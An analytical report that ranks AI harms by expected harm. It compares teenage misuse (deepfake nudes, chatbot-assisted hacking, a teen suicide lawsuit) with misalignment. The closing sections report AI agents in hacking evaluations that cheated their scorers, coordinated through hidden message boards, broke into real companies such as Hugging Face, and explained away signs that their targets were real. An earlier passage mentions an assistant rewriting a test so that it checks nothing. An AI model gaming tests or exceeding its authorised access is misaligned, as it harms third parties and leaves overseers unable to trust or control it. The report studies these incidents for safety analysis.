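# Ranking AI safety problems by expected harm: teenage misuse and the alignment problem

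## The two problems and what expected harm means

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety disagree about which dangers deserve attention first. Teenage misuse and the alignment problem are two very different candidates. Teenage misuse is the harmful use of AI by ordinary people without special skill or resources. Teenagers are the standard example, but the term also covers adults. Such misuse happens every day and mostly hurts one victim at a time. The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Everyday alignment failures are mild, but the ones that worry researchers most lie in the future and could kill a great many people, and nobody can measure their probability.

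A fifteen-year-old misuses AI by asking a chatbot for forty abusive messages about a classmate, each in a different voice, and posting them from forty fake accounts. Fake sexual images of classmates are the better-known case. The software does what its user wants, which is something cruel. In a different kind of failure, a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass, and the assistant rewrites the test so that it checks nothing. The programmer wanted a working program, and nobody wanted harm. Researchers call this misalignment, which means that an AI system acts on goals its developers did not intend.

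### How researchers divide the risks

A common scheme divides AI risks into four types. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's version for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks. This version sorts risks largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent.

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. Their example is a hacker who gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure.
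- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. "Knowingly" is very broad here, and covers a bias that the model picked up in training and follows as if by instinct.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realising it. An AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes out of the dealings of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any single one of them would not have prevented it.

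Sorting the dangers this way is meant to match each one with a remedy. Against misuse, a developer tries to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. Against misalignment, it tries to train the model better and to contain it as a company would an employee it does not trust. Shah and colleagues warn that the areas overlap. They consider only harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because a developer cannot wait for the first cases of such harm and learn from them. Their paper therefore does not cover the bully with forty accounts, although that case fits their definition of misuse.

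The label identifies the cause of a harm but not its size. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) therefore grades severity separately from cause. Its three causes are misuse, misalignment and "systemic" risks. Its three levels of severity are individual or local harm, catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and existential catastrophes, which do not allow recovery.

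Richard Ngo would rather drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, he says that people will misuse AI agents by sending them to act on their own. From then on, a misused agent looks much like a misaligned one, and the two differ only in who started them. He thinks the actor matters more than this distinction. Freely downloadable models look dangerous if terrorists are the ones who might build biological weapons, but they may help the defence if states are, since a state will have the AI anyway. A misaligned system on a single stray server is also a different threat from one that runs throughout a major military. Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, whether humans or AIs are in charge of it.

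Ngo's point about actors also applies to teenage misuse, although "I-know-it-when-I-see-it" power grabs are very different from cruelty at school, and a cruel teenager has no obvious place in his coalition. Teenage misuse is defined by the actor, someone with little skill and no money, which limits the harm as long as AI does not supply the missing skill.

### A chatbot that agrees with a suicidal teenager

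Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Raine mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations with ChatGPT, the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages. The chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. It is hard to say whether this harm is a case of teenage misuse or of the alignment problem.

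In its answer to the court, OpenAI attributes the harm at least in part to Raine's "misuse" and cites terms of service that forbid users to seek advice on self-harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The case nearly fits the letter of DeepMind's definition of misuse, because he asked for harmful help that the developer had prohibited. But defences against misuse are a poor remedy here, because they assume that the user is an adversary, and locking a boy in distress out of the software doesn't end his distress.

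His parents describe a defective product sold without a warning about known dangers. Eight American states made a related claim under consumer law in October 2026. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI, however, argued in suits over a mass shooting at a Florida university that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026).

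The case could also be a small alignment failure. OpenAI trains its models to direct people in danger to helplines, but concedes in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in rare cases a model "may not behave as intended". A plausible mechanism is that developers train chatbots partly on what users approve of, people tend to approve of agreement, and the model learns to agree, even with someone who has concluded that life is not worth living. Critics faulted GPT-4o, the model Raine used, for this agreeableness. OpenAI withdrew it from the consumer app in February 2026, as IBTimes UK noted in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

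The product reading and the alignment reading conflict. If OpenAI wanted an agreeable chatbot to keep people typing, the system did what its developer intended and the fault lies with the developer. The Raines' lawyer argues this when he says that Adam used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". If OpenAI did not want an agreeable chatbot, the death is a small example of the alignment problem. A forum post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that the usual labels leave little room for people who see a risk and accept it because they stand to gain. That complaint applies here too. Anyone who adds up AI harms by category can move this death from one category to another without any new facts. The eight states address both categories, and some of their demands would also restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned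 with human values.

The lawsuits have so far established little about how much of the harm the chatbot caused. Geo News, in *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), counted dozens of private suits alongside those of the states and noted that no court had established the states' allegations. A judge let most claims go ahead in an earlier case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), but that ruling decided whether the family could sue and did not address what caused the death.

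OpenAI says that Raine told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since he was eleven and that people he turned to had ignored him. It also says, in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that his parents quoted his chats selectively. Mathias Habib, a Lebanese fifteen-year-old, died in April 2026. His family says that he had no history of mental illness and that police investigators named long philosophical conversations with the chatbot as a contributing factor, as LBCI reports in *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If this account is correct, the objection that the boy was already ill does not apply to his case. But neither the account nor a chat log can show what he would have done without the chatbot.

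OpenAI's statistics do not close the gap. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people of all ages each week. At the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the same share would be 1.35 million.

The company warns that the estimate may change materially and that its detector raises false alarms. False alarms matter a lot when the event is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 2,000 is in danger, that the detector catches nine in ten of them, and that it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would then flag 0.145% of users, almost exactly the published figure, and more than two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. Even a perfect count would only show how many people bring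 such thoughts to a chatbot, and some of them may be alive because of the reply.

### Putting both problems on one scale

Expected harm is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its severity:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

where p is the probability of an outcome and s its severity. Take a small harm that is certain to befall a million people, and set it against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths. The gamble comes to 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths. The certain harm comes to a million small harms, and nobody can compare those with deaths until both are in the same unit.

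Public health compares such harms using the disability-adjusted life-year, which is one lost year of life in full health. A death counts as all the healthy years the person would still have had, and an illness counts as its duration times a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as being dead). Suppose each person who dies in the gamble loses 50 healthy years. The small harm might be a week of misery at a weight of one half, or two months at the same weight.

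| Outcome | Probability | People | Healthy years lost per person | Expected loss in healthy life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad week, certain | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0096 | about 9,600 |
| Two bad months, certain | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.083 | about 83,000 |
| A million deaths, one chance in a thousand | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 50,000 |

The gamble is about five times worse than the bad week, but the two bad months are worse than the gamble. The expected harms are equal when each victim of the certain harm loses about 18 days of full health. A modest disagreement about how bad the small harm is can therefore reverse a ranking of this kind. The weights are also judgements. Health economists drew them up for diseases, and it isn't obvious what weight to give a humiliation in front of the whole school.

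All of the gamble's expected harm is tail risk, the part that comes from rare and very severe outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000 nothing happens, and spending on prevention looks wasted. Grey and Segerie give the usual argument for prevention, at least for existential catastrophe, which is that humanity cannot learn from a mistake it does not survive. Others refuse to base the calculation on a guessed probability, which is all we have for advanced AI.

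The calculation should also count only marginal harm, which is harm that would not have happened without AI. Suppose 2,000 people die by suicide in a year after confiding in a chatbot. If 1,990 of them would have died anyway and the chatbot saved nobody, its marginal harm is ten deaths. If it also talked fifty other people out of suicide, it prevented forty more deaths than it caused. Lawsuits cannot supply this figure because they cover only people who came to harm. Harm that would have happened anyway must also be subtracted for most teenage misuse, since bullying existed long before AI. This subtraction makes much less difference for a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which by definition could not happen without AI.

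The comparison also depends on the time horizon, though it hardly changes if both risks stay constant. Over thirty years, a yearly one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster adds up to about 3%, and a harm that affects a million people every year adds up to thirty million cases. But if the disaster requires AI systems that do not exist yet, its expected harm may be close to zero over one year and far greater than all other harms over thirty. Counting people who are not yet born extends the horizon much further.

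### Why the largest problem may not be the best one to work on

The size of a problem only partly determines what another dollar or year of work on it would achieve. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited means, commonly use three criteria to choose where to give money or work: scale (how large the problem is), neglectedness (how little is done about it) and tractability (how much progress further work would make).

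Suppose a donor has $10 million to spend on either the rare disaster, with an expected loss of 50,000 life-years, or the bad week, with an expected loss of 9,600, and that 1% more money solves 0.1% of either problem. If the world already spends $1 billion on preventing the disaster, the donation adds 1% to that budget and saves 50 life-years. If the world spends only $10 million on the bad week, the donation doubles that budget, solves about 10% of the problem and saves 960 life-years, or about nineteen times as many. The 960 is generous because returns would diminish in practice. If the two budgets were swapped, the donation would save about five hundred times as many life-years when spent on the disaster as on the bad week.

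Shah and colleagues make a choice of this sort. They call structural risks a much bigger category than the others but leave them out, largely because an AI developer can do little about them. That is a judgement about tractability for a developer, and a legislature might well judge differently. There is at least some evidence that chatbots that agree too readily can be improved. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that met its standards rose from 77% to 91% between two versions of GPT-5. The tests scored only replies, though, and nobody has used the results to estimate lives saved.

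Comparable figures for the larger dangers are scarce. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability* describes a search for work that compared misuse and misalignment on both size and tractability. The search found one survey of experts, which didn't include their reasons, and nothing that compared the tractability of the two problems.

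The two problems are also connected. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do something terrible. Ngo expects work on the two problems to overlap. The same monitoring can catch a bad user and a bad agent, and searching for a hidden trigger planted by an attacker resembles searching for a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Both views can be right because they concern different kinds of work. Monitoring helps against both dangers, while training a model to follow instructions more faithfully also helps people who give it harmful instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that alignment methods that don't add to the risk of misuse are possible in principle,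 and they recommend control techniques and good governance in the meantime.

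## Fake sexual images made by teenagers

Fake nude pictures of classmates are the best-measured kind of teenage misuse, so they are a good place to try the arithmetic on real data. The usual tool is a "nudify" app, which turns a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude picture of them. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used one on more than thirty girls, whose faces they had copied from social media. The school temporarily suspended one boy, and the girls had to keep attending classes with the boys who made the pictures.

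To work out a yearly burden, we need to know how many victims there are, how badly they suffer and for how long. Researchers have counted victims several times, and their results differ by a factor of nine. There is very little evidence on severity and duration.

### How many teenagers make such images

The Westfield case appears in *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), Common Sense Media's report on a survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media is a non-profit that rates technology for families. It campaigns on this issue, and its AI institute takes money from AI companies, so it has incentives both to exaggerate the harm and to play it down. The communications firm Burson recruited the teenagers in November and December 2025 through online panels that people join voluntarily. A parent had to agree before handing over the device. Burson weighted the answers to match the census and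 puts the margin of error at 2.7 percentage points, which covers only chance and not any difference between families who join survey panels and families who don't.

Of these teenagers, 44% had seen sexual content that they believed was AI-made, most of them by accident. Eight percent had made some, 13% knew someone who had, and 18% fell into at least one of these groups. But these figures cover much more than fake nudes of classmates. Common Sense Media's definition includes pictures of people in revealing clothes, and about half of that 18% mentioned fictional characters. Answers about acquaintances also count the same maker many times, since 300 pupils who all know about one boy would each answer yes.

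Common Sense Media's (2026) results imply that about 10.6% of all teenagers had seen AI-made sexual content "depicting themselves or someone they know". The press release gives the figure as "almost a quarter", but the full report shows that this is a share of the 586 teenagers who had seen any AI-made sexual content. That group was 44% of all teenagers, so the overall share is 0.24 × 0.44. Similarly, the 11% who had seen such content of themselves are about 5% of all teenagers, and some of them had made it themselves.

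Fowler makes a similar slip in *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*. He writes that nearly two-thirds of those who had made such images, or knew someone who had, said the images involved people they knew personally. That figure, 63%, also includes images of the respondents themselves.

*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports far higher numbers from a January 2025 survey of 557 American teenagers. In this sample, 55.3% had used a nudify tool at least once to make a picture of themselves. 36.3% said somebody had made a naked AI image of them without their consent, and 33.2% said somebody had shared one without their consent.

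### How many are victims

Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, finds far fewer victims. Its *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the autumn of 2024. Six percent said that someone had made a deepfake nude (a realistic fake nude of a real person) of them, and 2% said they had made one of somebody else. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports that 4% of teenagers were victims and 2% were makers in late 2025. With samples of this size, the fall from 6% to 4% could easily be due to chance.

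UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, has the strongest sampling method. It worked with Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT on nationally representative household surveys in eleven countries. According to *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), at least 1.2 million children aged 12 to 17 in those countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some countries, this happened to one child in 25.

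| Survey | Respondents | Had made an image | Were victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 Americans, 13–17 | 8% (any AI-made sexual content) | about 5% had seen one of themselves, whoever made it |
| Steel | 557 Americans, 13–17 | 55.3% (of themselves) | 36.3% |
| Thorn, 2024 | 1,200 Americans, 13–20 | 2% (of someone else) | 6% |
| Thorn, 2025 | American teenagers, 13–17 | 2% (of someone else) | 4% |
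| UNICEF | children aged 12–17 in eleven countries | no figure | up to 4% in a single year |

Consent explains part of the difference between these figures. Steel's 55.3% made pictures of themselves, while Thorn asked only about pictures of other people. But Common Sense Media's 8% includes teenagers who made pictures of themselves, and it is still about a seventh of Steel's figure. Consent can't explain the gap between the victim figures, because Steel's 36.3% had explicitly not agreed.

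The wording of the questions may explain some of the remaining difference. Thorn described "realistic-looking nude photos or videos of a real person" and asked for a yes or a no. Steel described tools that show what people might look like without clothing, offered five answers from "never" to "on a regular basis", and counted anyone who had used them even once or twice. A teenager who had played with a crude body filter might therefore count as a user in Steel's survey but answer no in Thorn's.

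Steel's panel company showed 9,098 parents the full questionnaire, and only 967 agreed to let their child take part. Steel acknowledges that parents who agree to such a survey may well have unusual children, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between Steel's 36.3% and Thorn's 4%. If Thorn's figure is right, the 9,098 families would include about 364 victims. Steel's figure implies 351 victims among the 967 families who agreed. To explain the whole gap, the parents of nearly every victim would have had to agree, compared with 7% of other parents.

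Careless or false answers may also have distorted the results. Of the 936 children who agreed to take part, 264 fell outside the age range, even though the panel had picked them as suitable. Steel excluded them, but their number suggests that the panel had a poor idea of who was answering. Even a few careless answers can distort a low figure. If 2% of Thorn's respondents ticked "yes" without reading the question, they would make up half of the victims it counted.

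An estimate that 4% to 6% of American teenagers have ever been victims seems much more reliable than one of 36%. The true share could be higher, because victims can't report pictures they don't know about. Nobody has explained why 5% of boys but only 2% of girls in Thorn's latest survey said they were victims, although most of the makers in its earlier survey had targeted females. Some boys may have counted pictures they made of themselves or answered as a joke, or blackmailers may target boys more often.

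### What happens to the victims

Victims report anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts, according to work by England's Children's Commissioner that Common Sense Media cites. In the few studies that Steel reviews, victims worried when they were in public about who had seen the images, avoided social media and felt powerless. Some described permanent disruption to their lives. This is good evidence that the harm can last, but we can't tell from it what share of victims suffer for a week and what share for years.

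To learn how long the harm lasts, researchers would have to follow victims for years and compare them with similar teenagers who were not targeted. The comparison group matters because online harms often occur together. Thorn found that 67% of teenagers who had made or shared deepfake nudes or had faced sexual blackmail had also had other sexual interactions online, such as requests for nudes. A victim's depression may therefore have several causes. Steel also calls for long-term research, but for now the duration used in any burden estimate is a guess.

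Some teenagers doubt that deepfake nudes do much harm. About 9% of respondents to Thorn's 2024 survey thought they do not hurt the person shown, and 28% of that group gave the most common reason, that the pictures are fake. One sixteen-year-old argued that the panic will end once everybody knows this. The hypothesis is reasonable, and if it is right, the harm will shrink as people stop believing what they see. The Westfield girls' accounts are evidence against it, because they described humiliation in a school where people knew the pictures were fake.

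Victims also seek help less often than other teenagers expect they would. Thorn asked people who had never been targeted what they would do, and 62% said they would tell a parent or another trusted relative. Of the 82 actual victims, 34% had done so. Similarly, 53% of those never targeted said they would tell the police, but only 21% of victims had. The sample of victims is small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance alone. Asking for help can also go badly. Common Sense Media describes a Louisiana middle school that expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making fake nudes of her and her friends.

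### The yearly burden

For a round illustration, take 1.2 million victims, a disability weight of 0.1 and half a year of suffering:

1,200,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 60,000 healthy life-years

The first input comes from UNICEF and covers only eleven countries. This harm has no standard disability weight. The nearest substitutes are the weights for anxiety disorders in the Global Burden of Disease study, the usual source for such calculations. They are about 0.03 for mild anxiety, 0.13 for moderate and 0.52 for severe. The durations below are assumptions.

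| What the 1.2 million victims suffer | Calculation | Healthy life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mild anxiety for a month | 1,200,000 × 0.03 × 1/12 | 3,000 |
| The round illustration | 1,200,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 60,000 |
| A mixture: 70% mild for a month, 25% moderate for half a year, 5% severe for two years | 2,100 + 19,500 + 62,400 | 84,000 |
| Moderate anxiety for two years | 1,200,000 × 0.13 × 2 | 312,000 |

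The mixture row is probably the most realistic, and it gives a loss of about 26 days of full health per victim. Three-quarters of that loss falls on the 5% who suffer most, so everyday harm also has a heavy tail. Research on that group would improve the estimate more than another count of how many teenagers have seen a fake nude.

None of these rows includes deaths, and nobody knows how often victims die by suicide because of the images. If one victim in 1,000 did, and each lost 50 healthy years, the deaths would add 60,000 life-years. At one in 100,000, they would add 600.

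Some of this harm would have happened without AI. In Thorn's latest survey, 17% of the minors said that someone had shown or sent them another person's nudes without that person's consent. But a nudify app needs only a clothed photo, so it can be used against teenagers who have never taken a nude picture. If a third of the victims would otherwise have suffered something equally bad, the mixture falls from 84,000 to 56,000. So 60,000 is a defensible round number for the eleven countries, though it could be twenty times too high or five times too low. This equals the loss from 1,200 early deaths and can be weighed against a possible catastrophe in a break-even calculation.

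The same loss per victim, 0.07 years in the mixture, can be used for other populations. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17. At Thorn's rate of 4%, 840,000 of them would be victims at some point, or about 280,000 a year if the cases are spread over three years. The burden would be about 20,000 life-years annually. At Steel's rate of 36.3%, it would be about 180,000 life-years. For the whole world, with some 800 million people aged 12 to 17, even the number of victims is a guess. If 1% of them were victims each year, the annual burden would be about 560,000 life-years.

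### What healthy life-years leave out

A count of health losses leaves out violations of a person's rights unless they also make someone ill. A girl who never learns that a fake sexual image of her exists loses no healthy life-years, but most people would still say that its maker had wronged her. UNICEF likewise counts any child whose image is used as directly victimised.

The total also leaves out fear among people who are not victims. In Common Sense Media's survey, 67% of teenagers were at least somewhat worried that they might appear in a deepfake without their consent (71% of girls and 62% of boys). That would be about 14 million of 21 million teenagers. Even at a weight of 0.001, a thirtieth of the weight for mild anxiety, a year of such worry would amount to 14,000 lost healthy life-years, compared with 20,000 for the victims themselves. Whether faint worry deserves any weight is a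 matter of judgement, but counting it here would raise the total by more than half.

Among teenagers who worry about this, 14% had stopped posting pictures or videos of themselves because of the worry, and 9% had deleted some or all of their social media accounts. Those who deleted accounts make up about 6% of all teenagers, which is more than the share who are victims in Thorn's latest survey. These changes may not be entirely harmful, since many parents would welcome them. But a girl who withdraws from her friends' online life because a boy might misuse her photo loses something that disability weights don't cover.

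### What could reduce the harm

New criminal laws would probably add little deterrence, because the act is already a crime in the United States. Federal law bans sexual AI images of under-18s even when no real child is depicted, and 78% of the teenagers in Thorn's 2024 survey knew or guessed that making a deepfake nude of another minor is illegal. Prosecutors often leave such cases to schools and families. Steel suggests an exception for pictures that teenagers of the same age make and exchange by consent. If his figure of 55.3% is roughly right, about half the country's teenagers are offenders under the current law, so it can hardly be enforced as written.

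The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule. All the surveys described here were finished before the removal rule took effect, so they cannot show whether it works.

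The effect may be only modest. Someone has to request removal, and only 35% of the victims Thorn surveyed had reported the person responsible to a platform. Removal requests are also poorly suited to the ways the pictures spread. Among teenagers who had shared AI-made sexual content or knew someone who had, 55% said it was shared through disappearing social media stories and 48% said private group chats. A story usually disappears after 24 hours, well before the removal deadline, and by then classmates may have saved it. Common Sense Media says the commission and the state attorneys general may lack the staff for the work, and it wants victims to be able to sue the platforms.

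Restricting the tools looks more promising. The European Union is due to ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. Common Sense Media wants app stores to remove every nudify app. Determined users will find others, and Steel notes that many of these apps come from a grey market where age limits are unlikely to work well on their own. But many makers aren't determined, and most of the use that Steel found was experimental rather than habitual. Thorn questioned 24 young people who had made deepfake nudes of others. One said he was curious, and another had been dared to. The group had found the tools mainly through social media and search engines. Someone acting on a dare may give up if an app takes an hour to find. That delay would do less to stop the fourteen-year-old who told Thorn that he wanted revenge on a bully.

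Removing apps from stores does not stop a general chatbot from making the same pictures. To Vima's *UNICEF Warns 1 Million Children Exposed to AI Deepfakes* recounts that in January 2026 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, caused a scandal when it circulated semi-nude and sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent. The tool and its audience were on the same platform, a combination that UNICEF warned about in its statement that February. The risk is greater because no one has to look for a special app, but the remedy is simpler in one respect, since a single company can block such requests for all its users at once.

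Many victims and makers meet at school, but schools have so far done little. Forty-four percent of teenagers told Common Sense Media that school had taught them nothing about recognising fake or AI-made content. Only 13% of those who had seen AI-made sexual content would feel comfortable discussing a disturbing example with a teacher or counsellor. Steel found no difference in use between 13- and 17-year-olds, and concludes that lessons should start before the age of 13. Common Sense Media advises schools to agree on a procedure before the first case, which might at least keep them from expelling more victims. Neither Steel nor Common Sense Media offers a trial showing that such lessons reduce the number of victims.

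Without trials, any estimate of a school programme's value is guesswork. Suppose lessons cost $10 for each of America's 21 million teenagers and prevent a tenth of the 20,000 healthy life-years lost each year. They would cost $210 million and save 2,000 life-years, or $105,000 per life-year, which is expensive by public health standards. If Steel's count of victims were correct, the same lessons would cost about $12,000 per life-year. Removing a nudify app from a store costs almost nothing, so it would be worth doing even if it prevented far fewer cases.

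## Break-ins by teenagers with AI and by AI agents without instructions

Teenage misuse and the alignment problem now both lead to break-ins, whereas fake nudes of schoolgirls have so far been a problem only of misuse. Teenagers have broken into companies with a chatbot's help. In 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into companies that nobody had told them to attack. We can therefore compare the two problems by what the intruders took, how long it took somebody to notice, and who was held responsible.

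### Teenagers who hacked with a chatbot's help

Japanese police have made arrests in at least three such cases. In February 2025 they arrested boys aged 14, 15 and 16, who had allegedly got into other people's accounts at the phone company Rakuten Mobile and opened new lines there. The boys sold the lines for about 7.5 million yen, or $50,000. Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT* puts the number of lines at more than 1,000, while The Jordan Times' *Japanese teens arrested for using AI to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) puts it at at least 2,500.

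In December 2025 Tokyo police served a warrant on a 17-year-old from Osaka who had allegedly used a program he made with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million membership records from Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. He admitted it and told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun, according to Adnkronos' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). At that point nobody had confirmed any misuse of the data.

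The Bandai Channel case did more visible damage. A 15-year-old allegedly cancelled about 46,000 accounts at the anime streaming service, which had to suspend operations temporarily. Those figures deserve some caution because they come from OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database. Adnkronos' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026) reports that the boy continued after the company tried to block him.

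It's hard to say how much of this harm would have happened without AI. The Bandai boy found the weakness himself by studying the company's data traffic, then used ChatGPT to write a program that exploited it. The Rakuten boys had their own program and used ChatGPT to make it faster. Police had arrested the Kaikatsu suspect the month before over credit-card misuse, according to Digital Watch's *Japanese high-schooler suspected of hacking net-cafe chain using AI*. None of these boys was a complete beginner, so they only just fit the definition of teenage misuse. ChatGPT probably saved them time and may have done some programming that they couldn't.

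Arrests are also a poor sample because they leave out teenagers who were never caught and those who asked a chatbot for help without success.

### AI agents that attacked the wrong targets

The agents' break-ins all began in tests of hacking ability. In a typical test, the developer hides secret data, called the flag, on a practice machine and tells the model to break in and fetch it. Developers run these tests without the safeguards that block hacking in their public products, to find out the most a model can do. The agents had therefore been told to hack something, but not the companies they broke into.

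The largest case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, another research group.

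OpenAI later reported that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one part of a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

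The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had impossible tasks, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving anything. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the flags too, and most of those that joined the attack on Hugging Face were trying to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

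OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations, in six of 141,006 test runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that it had deleted records.
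- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's passwords to get further in.
- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed it in its first search. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

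### Misalignment or a badly configured test

At first Anthropic blamed the tests, calling the incidents in July "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The test instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems were off limits. A model that believes it is in a simulation has some reason to treat everything it finds as part of the simulation. On that explanation, DeepMind's scheme would class the incidents as mistakes, meaning cases where a system does harm without realising it.

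A similar defence exists for OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

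This mild reading is now hard to defend for the Hugging Face attack because of what the agents wrote in their reasoning. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In its search, METR found three to six agents that considered telling a human, but none that told one.

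METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could redact the report. The investigators also left much of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Still, the investigators read many of the messages themselves, and the quotations are explicit enough that an error in the counts would hardly change the overall conclusion.

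Anthropic changed its mind too, concluding in its September assessment that the models showed two forms of misalignment. They explained away evidence that the targets were real, and they kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. The best support comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 in the middle of the incident and altered the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit possible harm, but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the task's history.

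Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Internet access in that test was deliberate, so accidental access can't explain every case.

Both readings contain a true claim about causes. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and it is probably right. But poor isolation explains only why the harm reached real companies, not why a model that has found a real company keeps attacking it. And OpenAI had isolated its agents, at least by its own standards, before they broke out.

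The Hugging Face attack therefore counts as misalignment under this report's definition, because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended and often wrote that they knew this. Mythos 5 is a slightly weaker case. Opus 4.7 is the most doubtful case, because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise and attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that it lacked permission.

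### Damage, growth, detection and liability

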